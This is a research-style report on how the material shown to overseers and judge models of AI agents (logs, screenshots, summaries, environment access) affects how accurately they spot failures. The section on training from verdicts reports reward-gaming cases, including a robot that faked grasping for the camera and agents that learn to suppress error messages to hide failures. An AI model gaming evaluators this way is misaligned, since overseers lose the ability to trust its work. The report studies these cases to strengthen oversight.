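# What overseers are shown of an AI agent's work, and how it changes the accuracy of their judgments

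## Agent episodes, overseers and what an overseer can be shown

An AI agent is an AI model that a developer has set up to plan, reason and use tools in a loop to carry out real-world tasks. This is roughly the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". The tools may include a web browser, a computer's desktop or a memory for notes. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the methodology page of a survey of 30 agent products, describes agents as working with little human oversight, breaking high-level goals into subgoals, acting directly on the world, and coping with instructions that leave much unspecified.

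Those traits make an agent's work hard to check. A user hands over a loosely worded task and later gets a message that it is complete. How accurately someone can judge whether it is depends partly on what they can look at, which may be the message, a list of the agent's clicks, pictures of its screen, or the files and pages that it changed. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) measured this for agents that had caused harm, changing what the judging model could observe while keeping the model and the definition of harm the same. Of 127 harms, the judge caught 60% when it read the record of the agent's steps and 78% when it inspected the environment afterward, and each version caught some that the other missed. The inspecting version also made about two dozen tool calls per episode on one test set, while the other made a single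 request, so the difference in evidence may not explain the whole gap.

### What an episode records

An agent episode is one complete run of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the last action. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, collected 1,302 episodes of agents working in web browsers, and experts labelled each one. They write the record of an episode as a sequence:

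o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Here o is an observation of the browser, r is the reasoning the agent writes to itself before acting (its chain of thought), and a is the action, which leads to the next observation. The full recorded sequence is the trajectory, and the action log contains only the actions. Each observation in this benchmark comes in three forms, which are a screenshot, the browser's internal tree of page elements, and an accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a text list of the elements with their labels and states, made for assistive software such as screen readers.

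The final state is the condition in which the agent leaves the files, pages or database it worked on. The trajectory may not cover all of it, because parts may never have appeared on the agent's screen.

### Who oversees an agent

The overseer is the person or system that judges an episode or approves an action in it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and lists several arrangements that need less of their time: checkpoints at which the agent pauses for approval, monitoring while it runs, review of work in batches, and oversight with help from AI. Users seem to prefer to review work afterwards. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a computer-using agent,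 and eight wanted to leave the agent running and come back to review.

The overseer may also be a language model, called a judge model. A direct judge receives fixed material in one request, while an agentic judge has tools and chooses what to inspect. Developers use judge models to score agents on benchmarks and to pick episodes for training the next agent. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that wrong verdicts corrupt both the benchmark scores and the training data.

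### The view

A view is the part or rendering of an episode that the overseer gets. We can treat it as a function V, so that an overseer J who is given the view V(E) of an episode E returns the verdict J(V(E)). Lù and colleagues define such a function for each judge, and note that it can range from a bare list of actions to another model's digest of all the observations. The notation separates the view from the overseer, and an experimenter can vary either one. If a good and a bad episode yield the same view, no overseer can tell them apart. With an agentic judge, the view also depends on what the judge decides to look up.

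The smallest view in common use is the final output, meaning the agent's last message or answer. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) shows one judge only a customer's request and the agent's reply, and shows another judge every step.

An action log also shows the overseer what the agent did, though how much it reveals depends on the kind of action. Setia and colleagues remark that an overseer can tell what a shell command does by reading it, which isn't true of a click. Log entries can also be false. In the Magentic-UI study, a participant believed a log that listed three items as added to a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser had gained only two.

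Screenshots show what the agent had on screen. Rosset and colleagues compare two established judges that use them differently. The WebVoyager judge receives the screenshots (the last 30 if there are more) and the agent's final answer, but no action log. WebJudge receives the full action log and a selection of the most relevant screenshots, but no final answer. For phone agents, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a judge that receives every screenshot with a red dot where the agent tapped, which helps the judge tell what was tapped. Another method in the same comparison pairs the last screenshot with a text tree of the screen's elements, the phone equivalent of an accessibility tree.

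The agent's reasoning usually accompanies the log, with one passage per action. A model-written summary replaces some or all of the record. In the NNetNav method, which Lù and colleagues also tested, one model describes what changed from page to page and the judge reads that description.

The last kind of view is access to the environment itself. For tasks that change data in synthetic environments, *Fara-1.5* (2026) compares the database row by row before and after the run, and a judge model then checks that the differences match the intended change "and nothing else". *OpenComputer* (2026) uses hand-coded checks of the exact application state. These matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a judge model that worked from the trajectory. Because the comparison changes both the kind of judge and the view, it doesn't isolate the effect of access.

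Most views used in practice combine several kinds of information. For example, the judge in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) receives the goal, each action with its web address and reasoning, the final accessibility tree, and the first and last screenshots.

### An invented example: the cancelled meeting

In an invented episode, a user tells an agent, "Cancel my planning meeting this Thursday." The meeting repeats every week. The agent opens Thursday's entry and clicks the delete button. A dialog offers a choice between this event, this and following events, and all events, similar to the one Google's *Delete an event* describes for repeating events. The agent selects "All events" and confirms. The calendar returns to the current week, where Thursday's slot is now empty, and the agent reports that the task is done.

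| View | What the overseer gets | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | "Done" | Nothing; a correct run could end the same way |
| Last screenshot | This week's calendar, Thursday's slot empty | Thursday's meeting is gone |
| Accessibility tree of the last page | The same week as a text list | The same |
| Action log | Click [12], click [31], click [44], click [46] | Four clicks, with no sign of what element 44 was |
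| Agent reasoning | "A dialog has opened. I will confirm the deletion." | That there was a dialog, but not which option the agent chose |
| Model-written summary | "The agent opened the meeting and deleted it." | Nothing; the summary omits the dialog |
| All screenshots | Among them, the dialog with "All events" selected | The wrong choice, to an overseer who notices that frame |
| Access to the environment | Next week's calendar, with no meeting | The rest of the series is gone too |

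Some of these cells could easily have been different. If the agent had written "the meeting repeats, so I will choose all events", its reasoning would have revealed the mistake. An overseer can also combine views. Element 44 means nothing by itself, but an overseer with both the log and the dialog's accessibility tree can look up the number and find the label "All events". The mixture of views in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* would not help here, because it leaves out every screen between the first and the last.

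The dialog is strong but not conclusive evidence, since a screenshot of a selected option does not prove that the deletion went through. Next week's calendar is conclusive if the overseer knows that the meeting used to be there. In one of Setia and colleagues' cases, the judge that inspected only the final state could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. Comparing the states before and after, as in *Fara-1.5*, avoids this problem.

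An overseer can misjudge this episode in two ways. The problem is missing evidence if the overseer approves after seeing only the last screenshot, which doesn't show the decisive fact. It is unused evidence if the overseer has all the screenshots but scrolls past the dialog. Providing more material can fix the first problem but may well make the second worse.

The agent did cancel Thursday's meeting, but the loss of the other meetings is a side effect, a change that the task did not ask for. Papers differ on whether a side effect makes an episode a failure. Lù and colleagues have their annotators record side effects separately from success, whereas Rosset and colleagues generally count an episode with a material side effect as a failure, because they assume users would not forgive one. This report counts the calendar episode as failed. In a similar case recorded in *VeriCUA* (2026), a user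 asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. A verifier that read the device's media store did not pass the run, but two other judges did.

The final state does not always show whether an agent did its task correctly. In Mohammadi's example, a support agent refunds the correct amount but skips the required eligibility check. The customer gets the same reply and the same money as in a proper run, so an overseer can detect the fault only by seeing the agent's steps.

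### Measuring how accurate an overseer is

To score an overseer, an experimenter compares its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts that the experiment treats as true. Suppose that an overseer judges 100 episodes, of which 40 succeeded:

| Reference label | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

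A false acceptance is a failed episode that the overseer judges successful. There are 12 among the 60 failures, a rate of 20%. A false rejection is a successful episode that the overseer judges failed. There are 4 among the 40 successes, a rate of 10%. Precision is the share of accepted episodes that succeeded, which is 36 of 48, or 75%. Recall is the share of successful episodes that the overseer accepted, which is 36 of 40, or 90%.

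Plain accuracy is 84% in the table, but this measure can overstate how well an overseer tells success from failure. An overseer who accepts everything scores 90% on a set where 90% of the episodes succeeded. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on successful episodes and the accuracy on failed ones, which gives (90% + 80%) / 2 = 85% in the table and 50% for the overseer who accepts everything. Cohen's kappa measures how far the overseer's agreement with the reference labels exceeds the agreement expected by chance, given how often the overseer and the labels each give each verdict. It is 0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement, and 0.68 in the table.

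Precision depends on the share of episodes that succeed, even when the overseer's error rates stay the same. If the overseer still accepts 20% of bad episodes and rejects 10% of good ones, but only 10 of the 100 episodes succeed, it accepts 9 good episodes and 18 bad ones, and precision drops from 75% to 33%. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where agents succeed more or less often.

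Papers use terms differently. Mohammadi treats the faulty episode as the positive class, so his recall is the share of faults that a judge flags, and his false alarms are false rejections. Lù and colleagues found that none of 12 judges reached 70% precision, which they describe as 30% of trajectories being wrongly marked successful. That 30% is a share of the accepted episodes, whereas the false acceptance rate is a share of the failed ones.

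### What each kind of error costs

False acceptance matters most to oversight because the overseer then stops checking. In the calendar example, the user who accepts "Done" has no reason to open next week's page. According to Google's help page, deleting an event also removes it from the calendars of everyone invited, and deleted events stay in the trash for 30 days. An overseer can restore the series if they catch the error in that time, but after approving the episode they may not learn of the loss until nobody turns up, perhaps too late. In training, a false acceptance adds a failed run to the examples that the next agent learns from.

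A false rejection usually leads to a second look or a second attempt, so it does less harm than a false acceptance. But it also discards good training data and makes agents look worse than they are. The rule-based checks that came with the benchmarks in Lù and colleagues' study had a recall of only 55.9%, and on one benchmark they gave GPT-4o a success rate of 25.6%, compared with 42.3% from experts. False rejections also wear out reviewers. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 33% of clean runs, and he calculates that if 5% of real traffic were faulty, only 9% of its flags would be correct. A reviewer who has to open about eleven flagged episodes to find one faulty one may soon stop checking them.

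An experiment on views has to report both false acceptance and false rejection rates, because a stricter overseer tends to accept fewer bad episodes and reject more good ones, even if it is no better at telling them apart. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge, false acceptance on 140 episodes fell from 45% to 10%, but false rejection rose from 24% to 44%, and kappa improved only from 0.31 to 0.43.

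Judges shown the same material also differ in how readily they accept an agent's work. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) gave several judges the same text-only view of 292 episodes from Lù and colleagues' benchmark. The generative language models were cautious, with precision of 77–89% and recall of 35–65%, while a decision model called Kev-4B accepted far more freely, with precision of 65% and recall of 88%. In *OSReward* (2026), where the main setting shows judges five screenshots, 88% of the errors were false acceptances.

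## Working out what a given view can and cannot reveal

Each view limits how accurate an overseer can be, and an experimenter can sometimes calculate that limit before running any judges. If a failed episode and a successful one yield the same view, no overseer can tell them apart. Deciding at random doesn't help, because both episodes then have the same chance of being accepted.

### The best accuracy a view allows

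The same reasoning applies to whole sets of episodes. Let P be the distribution of views that successful episodes produce, and Q the distribution that failed ones produce. Suppose an overseer accepts an episode only if its view is on a chosen list. The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference that any list can achieve between the share of successes accepted and the share of failures accepted. TV is 0 if successes and failures produce the same views equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same view.

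An overseer who accepts the views on a list A is right about a share P(A) of the successes and a share 1 − Q(A) of the failures. The balanced accuracy is therefore

(P(A) + 1 − Q(A)) / 2 = (1 + P(A) − Q(A)) / 2 ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

When successes and failures are equally common, this limit also applies to plain accuracy. Equivalently, the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate add up to at least 1 − TV. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) connects limits of this kind to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that any test will sometimes err unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap.

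Suppose agents attempt the calendar task 100 times, with 50 successes and 50 failures, and the overseer sees only the last screenshot. In 30 of the failures, the meeting is still there. In the other 20, the agent deleted the whole series, which leaves the same empty slot as a success.

| Last screenshot | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday's slot empty | 50 | 20 |
| Meeting still there | 0 | 30 |

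The best rule is to accept an empty slot. It accepts all the successes and 40% of the failures (20 of 50), so the total variation distance is 0.6 and the best possible accuracy is 80%. A more capable judge model would still accept those 20 failures.

An overseer can reduce false acceptances here only by also rejecting good work that they can't tell apart from bad. Rejecting half of the empty slots at random would cut false acceptance to 20%, but it would raise false rejection from zero to 50% and lower accuracy to 65%. Rejecting all of them would replace 20 false acceptances with 50 false rejections, which makes sense only if a false acceptance does more than two and a half times as much harm as a false rejection.

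These figures assume that all the successes look alike. If only 10 of the 50 successes looked like the 20 bad episodes, the overseer would do best to reject every episode that looked that way, and could reach 90% accuracy.

Real views rarely repeat exactly, because clock times and wording differ from run to run, so counting identical views would put TV close to 1 even if the views differed only in those details. One alternative is to build matched pairs. For example, we could run the calendar task twice, with a different choice in the dialog each time, and check whether the views differ in any relevant way.

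An existing judge's two error rates also give a lower limit on TV, which is at least 1 minus their sum. For the older and newer models that Rosset and colleagues put inside the WebVoyager judge, the rates add up to 69% and 54%, giving lower limits of 0.31 and 0.46 (ignoring sampling error). Both models were given the same material, so the older one probably left some of the evidence unused. A low limit doesn't show that TV is low, because the judge may have missed evidence that the view contains.

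### Why more information can help or hurt

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every purpose. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of his condition in which one signal is at least as informative as another if we could generate the second from the first, possibly adding random noise, without knowing the true state. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when the first signal is at least as useful in every decision problem, which is how *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) introduces the ordering.

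The easy half of the proof shows that extra information can't hurt an ideal judge. A judge with every screenshot can ignore all but the last one and decide as it would have with that one alone, so its best result with the larger view is at least as good. By the same argument, an ideal judge can't learn more from a summary written from the trajectory than from the trajectory itself.

Many pairs of views can't be ranked this way. An action log and a final screenshot each contain information that we can't reconstruct from the other. So do the trajectory and the final state, which Setia and colleagues compared as sources of evidence. In these cases, the better choice may depend on which faults are common and how much harm each kind of error does.

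When overseers judge only whether an agent succeeded or failed, one view ranks above another if it allows a false rejection rate at least as low at every false acceptance rate. A single accuracy score can't establish that. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) ran a comparable check on several AI models' predictions. It scored them under a family of payoff functions and found one model more informative than all the others under every one.

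Real overseers differ from the ideal judge because they may handle the extra material badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study a person who has some information H and then receives a signal A from an AI system. They split the effect of the signal into two parts:

benefit of A = value of A to an ideal user who already has H − penalty for using it imperfectly

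The first part is never negative, but the penalty can exceed it. The main example is correlation neglect, where a person treats two pieces of evidence as independent although both rest on the same facts. This person still gains from the AI's signal if the overlap is small, but a weak AI system makes their decisions worse if the overlap is intermediate.

Their model concerns advice to a decision-maker, but an overseer could easily make the same mistake with an agent's record. Suppose an agent reports "done" after 90% of its successes and 60% of its failures, so the report multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. A screenshot halves the odds. An overseer who starts from even odds should put the chance of success at 43% and reject the work. If the record also includes a summary and a log note that only repeat the agent's report, the estimate should stay at 43%. But an overseer who counts the report,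 summary and note as separate confirmations gets odds of 1.5³ × 0.5, or about 1.69, which is a 63% chance of success, and accepts the work.

Emmons and colleagues show that a person who usually, but not always, picks the better option can also have a higher error rate with complete information than with less. Overseers may also fail to find the important item in a long record, and some judge models score worse when they receive more input.

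### Telling missing evidence from unused evidence

An overseer's shortfall from perfect accuracy has two parts:

100% − overseer's accuracy = (100% − best accuracy with the view) + (best accuracy with the view − overseer's accuracy)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost because the view leaves out evidence, and the second is the accuracy lost because the overseer doesn't use the evidence it shows. If an overseer scores 72% in the calendar example, 20 points of the shortfall come from the screenshot and 8 from the overseer. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures a version of the second loss. It calculates how much more a rational decision-maker would gain from the available signals than people actually did.

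We seldom know the best accuracy an overseer could reach with a realistic view, but we can test individual verdicts. We can start with an episode that the overseer misjudged and identify the decisive fact. In the calendar example, that fact is that the agent selected "All events". We then check whether the original view contained the fact, tell it to the overseer, and ask for a new verdict.

| Was the fact in the original view? | The verdict becomes correct | The verdict stays wrong |
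|---|---|---|
| No | Missing evidence | The fact was missing, but supplying it is not enough |
| Yes | Unused evidence: the overseer overlooked it | Unused evidence: the overseer did not understand it, or applied a different standard |

The right-hand column matters because an overseer can have access to a fact without being able to judge it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of an evaluator who has a complete mathematical proof but isn't competent to say whether it is correct. In the calendar example, an overseer might know that the whole series is gone but still accept the episode because Thursday's meeting was cancelled. The disagreement there is about what counts as success, so a clearer definition of success would help more than another screenshot.

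An overseer who is told a fact may also infer that somebody thinks it important, and that alone may change the verdict. The experimenter should word the fact neutrally ("the agent selected 'All events'"), without calling the choice a mistake. The experimenter should also state the corresponding fact for successful episodes, and give a comparison group a true but irrelevant fact. If irrelevant facts also turn acceptances into rejections, the overseer is reacting to being told something rather than to the evidence. Judge models can give different answers to the same request, so the experimenter should run each condition several times.

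If a view lacks the evidence an overseer needs, the overseer needs a different view, but if the overseer does not use evidence that is there, a shorter view, a highlighted step or a better overseer may help. Some experiments have measured how much each problem contributes to judges' errors.

### When the agent learns from the overseer's verdicts

So far the set of episodes has been fixed. If the overseers' verdicts are also used to train the agent, failures that look like successes can become more common, because the agent is rewarded for them.

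OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes joint work with DeepMind, gives an early example. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behavior and chose the one closer to the goal. The researchers used these choices to build a model of what the person wanted, then trained the agent to satisfy that model. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators estimate depth. Because this fix changed the view, it suggests that the main problem was missing evidence rather than careless evaluators.

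*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that grew out of such work. Let G(s) be the true value of an episode s. The human sees only an observation O(s), forms a belief about which episodes could have produced it, and judges by the average value of those episodes, G_obs(s). The true performance of an agent's policy π, J(π), is the average of G over all the episodes the policy produces, and its apparent performance, J_obs(π), is the average of G_obs over the same episodes. Standard RLHF treats the human as having seen everything, so it favors the policy with the highest J_obs.

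The human overestimates an episode when G_obs is greater than G and underestimates it when G_obs is smaller. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF favors with the truly best policy, and define two failures:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the average overestimate is larger, and so is apparent performance. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.
- *Overjustification*: the average underestimate is smaller, but true performance is worse. The agent gives up something of value to make its good work visible. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

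They prove that the policy RLHF favors must show at least one of these failures if it does not maximize J, the best policy does not maximize J_obs, and the same state always produces the same observation. J_obs − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The favored policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the favored policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

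An evaluator who sees only the output of an agent's commands can misinterpret missing output, as two examples show. In the first, an agent installs CUDA, software for running computations on graphics cards, and can suppress error messages. When the log doesn't include anything about CUDA, the evaluator thinks that the agent either skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the evaluator underestimates the chance that the agent hid a failure, the agent learns to hide its errors. In the second example, a successful installation of another package normally produces no message. If the evaluator too readily assumes that the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Recording each command and whether it succeeded would remove the ambiguity in both cases.

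Lang and colleagues ran both examples with simulated evaluators. The agent's behavior switched where predicted, except in four settings of the second example. The theorem describes the best policy with unlimited feedback and doesn't cover how quickly or how often practical training would reach it. The main lesson for anyone testing a view is that an error rate measured on existing agents may underestimate the error rate for agents later trained on verdicts from that view.

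The theory also assumes that a human comparing episodes prefers the better-looking one with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference in expected value, and that the human holds beliefs about complete sequences of states. Lang and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic. They also leave out an agent's reports about its own work, which are a large part of what overseers of current agents see.

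The human in the model also doesn't know the agent's policy. If an ideal reasoner did know it, J_obs would equal J, but the reasoner would be right only on average. In the calendar example, the reasoner would give each empty slot a 71% chance of being a success but couldn't tell which 20 of the 70 had failed.

If researchers know what the human believes after each observation, they can account for those beliefs when interpreting the feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four settings where standard RLHF had failed. It produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction can't always work. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so researchers can learn from the feedback only the average value the human places on the two outcomes.

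Lang and Forré later replaced beliefs about complete sequences with beliefs about a limited set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. They suggest using large AI models to represent those beliefs, but leave experiments to future work. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the 2024 result for agents judged mainly on final outcomes. They object that someone must specify the belief states by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks.

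Other work limits what we can conclude from the theory. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant with exactly the human's goals may have to withhold an observation to communicate something more important, so hidden information isn't proof of bad aims. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from a person's failure to predict what will happen after the interaction. A user who watched every screen of the calendar episode could still fail to foresee that colleagues would miss next month's meeting.

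## Setting up an experiment that compares views

Calculations like these can show the best accuracy that a view allows. To find out how accurate real overseers are with it, an experimenter has them judge the same episodes from different views. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix a set of agent episodes, and save everything about them.
2. Obtain a reference label for each episode.
3. Render each episode in every view under test.
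4. Assign overseers to episodes and views.
5. Fix the time and tools that the overseers may use.
6. Collect a verdict and a confidence rating for each judgment.
7. Compare the views, using an analysis chosen in advance.

### Fixing the episodes and rendering the views

Every view should come from the same recorded runs. Otherwise, a difference in results between two views may be due to differences between the runs. While the agent works, the experimenter should save anything that might be used in a view, including screenshots, accessibility trees, actions, reasoning, and the state of the environment before and after. Much of this is hard to recover later, particularly on live websites. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to retake some screenshots by hand because the agent had captured the page before it loaded.

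Some failures are so easy to recognize that they don't help compare views. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 episodes in Lù and colleagues' benchmark that ran over the step budget, and the benchmark's annotators had labelled 94% of them as failures. An overseer who knew only the number of steps could judge most of these episodes correctly, so overseers would score well on a set full of them whichever view they were given.

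An even split between successful and failed episodes is a sensible default. Plain accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, and the false acceptance and false rejection rates are estimated from the same number of episodes. Ideally, each task has one success and one failure, so that overseers can't score well by guessing which tasks agents find hard. An experimenter who has too few failures can pair a successful run with a different instruction, although these mismatches may be easier to spot than real mistakes.

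### Choosing the reference label

The reference label can come from a program that checks the final state, or from experts who see more than the overseers under test.

A program applies the same rule every time and can inspect data that never appeared on screen, but it may reject good work that its author did not foresee. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, and the check failed it because the answer had to match the park's name exactly. Such errors can reverse a comparison. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks where these checks understated GPT-4o's success rate, they ranked it below Qwen2.5-VL, even though the experts scored GPT-4o 9 points higher.

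A program can also pass runs that it should fail. *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark by Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) for agents that work with images and simulated apps, scores how closely the final database matches the expected one and gives partial credit. Among runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, about half (52% for GPT-5.4 and 48% for Claude 4.5 Opus) failed a judge model's fuller review. The agents had usually performed the main action but got a detail wrong, missed an instruction or caused a side effect. An exact comparison would be stricter, but it would still pass Mohammadi's support agent, which skipped the eligibility check.

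Such a check is worth testing before relying on it. Ma and colleagues gave a strong model the expected result for each task and had it attempt the task. They reasoned that a failure would point to a fault in the task or the check. Human reviewers then went through 300 tasks, corrected about 50 and discarded 42.

Experts can recognize a success that nobody anticipated, and they can judge how the agent worked as well as the result. The six experts in Lù and colleagues' study read the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the accessibility trees and the environment itself when the screenshots weren't enough. But this takes time. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agent work, annotators needed about 20 minutes per episode on one benchmark and 30 on another. At that pace, two experts labeling 200 episodes each would need 130 to 200 hours in total.

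Experts also miss failures. Rosset and colleagues hired annotators to judge 106 episodes, first on their own and then after reading an automated verifier's verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. In one episode, the user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator trusted the result because the agent had set the right filters, but the filtered list showed a cheaper car.

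Some of those changes may reflect deference to the verifier rather than better judgment. The annotators' agreement with it rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63 after they read its reasoning. Scoring the verifier against the revised labels would therefore inflate its score, so labellers should not see the verdicts of any overseer under test. The annotators for *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle risk, did not see the judge models' labels. *LocalLSTC* (2026), which tests a design for desktop agents, also hid from its annotators which method had produced each run.

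Labellers and overseers need the same written definition of success. One of Rosset and colleagues' experts rechecked 30 episodes that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labelled successful, and judged 8 to be failures under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines. In an experiment that mixed the two standards, disagreements about the definition would look like effects of the view. The definition should also state whether it covers the outcome or the process, because an agent blocked by a login page may have done everything right without achieving the user's goal. Rosset and colleagues collect separate labels for outcome and process. Their annotators agreed less about process (kappa 0.45) than about outcome (0.57).

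The labels should rest on at least as much evidence as the richest view under test. Suppose experts label the calendar episode a success from the last screenshot. If an overseer opens next week's calendar, finds the series gone and rejects the episode, the experiment would record this correct rejection as an error. The safest way to label an episode is probably to compare the states before and after it, have experts judge it with the whole trajectory and access to the environment, and review it further if the two results conflict.

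Some episodes have no single right label. *AURA-Eval* dropped four items because the user's request was unclear and another four because more than one label was defensible. Dropping such cases makes every view look more accurate, so the experimenter should report how many were dropped. *AURA-Eval* also kept each annotator's original label separate from the final one, which lets others see how much the annotators disagreed.

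### When labellers see exactly what the judge sees

Ma and colleagues had three experts label 100 episodes using exactly the information that the judge model had, so that disagreements could not come from a difference in evidence. Pairs of experts agreed on an average of 89.3% of the episodes, with a kappa of 0.78. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 86%. It accepted 2 of the 56 episodes that the majority failed and rejected 12 of the 44 that the majority passed.

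This design shows how well the judge does the same task as people, but it can't show how many errors a poor view causes. In the 100 calendar runs described earlier, 20 of the 50 failures left the same empty slot as a success. If the experts and the judge saw only the last screenshot, they would probably all accept every empty slot. They would then agree on all 100 runs and be wrong about 20. To count those errors, the experimenter would need a second set of labels from people who could see the rest of the calendar.

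### How label errors limit measurable accuracy

An overseer who is always right will still disagree with a wrong label. Let a be the overseer's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. If the overseer's errors are unrelated to the labellers' errors, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A perfect overseer scores 1 − e, and any difference between two views shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e.

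Agreement between labellers gives a rough estimate of e. If two labellers err independently, each at rate e, they agree on a share (1 − e)² + e² of the episodes. Lù and colleagues had a second person label some of their episodes and found 89.3% agreement, which implies that each labeller erred on 5.7%. Scored against one labeller's judgments, a perfect overseer would then get 94%, and a true gain of 10 points would be measured as 8.9. Rosset and colleagues' labellers disagreed about the outcome of 22 of 106 episodes, which implies an error rate of about 12%, so a perfect overseer would score only 88%.

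A majority vote helps if the labellers' errors are independent. Three labellers who each err on 5.7% of episodes would then produce a wrong majority on only 0.9%. But labellers often make the same mistake, as the 31 changes from success to failure suggest. Shared mistakes don't show up as disagreement, so high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. An overseer that makes the same mistakes as the labellers will also score better than it should, which favors whichever view is most like the one the labellers used.

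### Assigning overseers to episodes and views

A judge model can judge every episode in every view, because it doesn't remember earlier requests unless the experimenter includes them. A person who has seen the dialog with "All events" selected will remember it, and can't then judge the same episode from the last screenshot as if for the first time. Each person should therefore normally see an episode only once.

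A person can still use more than one view if the episodes differ. With two views, A and B, and two sets of episodes, the experimenter can divide people into four groups:

| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | View A, set 1 | View B, set 2 |
| 2 | View B, set 1 | View A, set 2 |
| 3 | View A, set 2 | View B, set 1 |
| 4 | View B, set 2 | View A, set 1 |

In a counterbalanced experiment, each view appears equally often with each set of tasks and in each half of the experiment, so a harder set or a tired reviewer affects both views equally. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counterbalanced their final study, with two correct and two incorrect results in each set. In an earlier study, they used different tasks for each of three displays, so the differences in accuracy they found may have come from the tasks.

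Showing one person two views of an episode makes sense when the experiment tests what a supplement adds, as in Rosset and colleagues' two-stage procedure. But people may also change their minds simply because they looked again, so the experimenter should have a comparison group take a second look without any new material.

### Time, tools and answers

A time limit affects the comparison, because a short one hurts overseers reading a long record more than those reading a summary. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues set a soft limit of five minutes per task, with a timer that turned red. They also let participants use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves. The researchers suspect that this made the results for the two displays more similar. An overseer with a browser can see more than the display under test shows, so the experimenter should either remove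 such tools or record who used them and report those judgments separately.

Participants then answered yes or no to whether the result was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Experimenters can use the ratings to measure overconfidence. They can also order the answers from a confident no to a confident yes, then vary the cutoff for acceptance to compare the views' false rejection rates at the same false acceptance rate.

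In their earlier study, participants could also answer "Insufficient information to confirm." During the study, the researchers realized that this was a valid answer for several tasks, and the first author decided which ones before the analysis. It would be safer to decide this before anyone takes part. One possible rule is to count the answer as right if the view fits both a success and a failure that could realistically have occurred. In the calendar example, the answer would be right for someone who saw only the last screenshot, with its empty slot, but wrong for someone whose view included the dialog.

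If "insufficient" simply counted as correct, a view that showed nothing could score 100%. So the experimenter should report separately how often overseers reached the correct verdict and how often they recognized that they couldn't. Asking every overseer for a best guess as well keeps the views comparable.

### How many judgments the experiment needs

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, 12 people each judged four results with one display and four with another, which makes 48 judgments per display. They were right on 35 with the first (72.9%) and 37 with the second (77.1%), a gap of 4.2 points. Treating the judgments as independent, the standard error of the gap is

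√(0.729 × 0.271 / 48 + 0.771 × 0.229 / 48) = 0.088

The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −13 to +21 points, so the second display could be much better than the first or considerably worse.

To plan a larger experiment, we choose the gap d that we want to detect and the chance of detecting it, called the power. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments per view is

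n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

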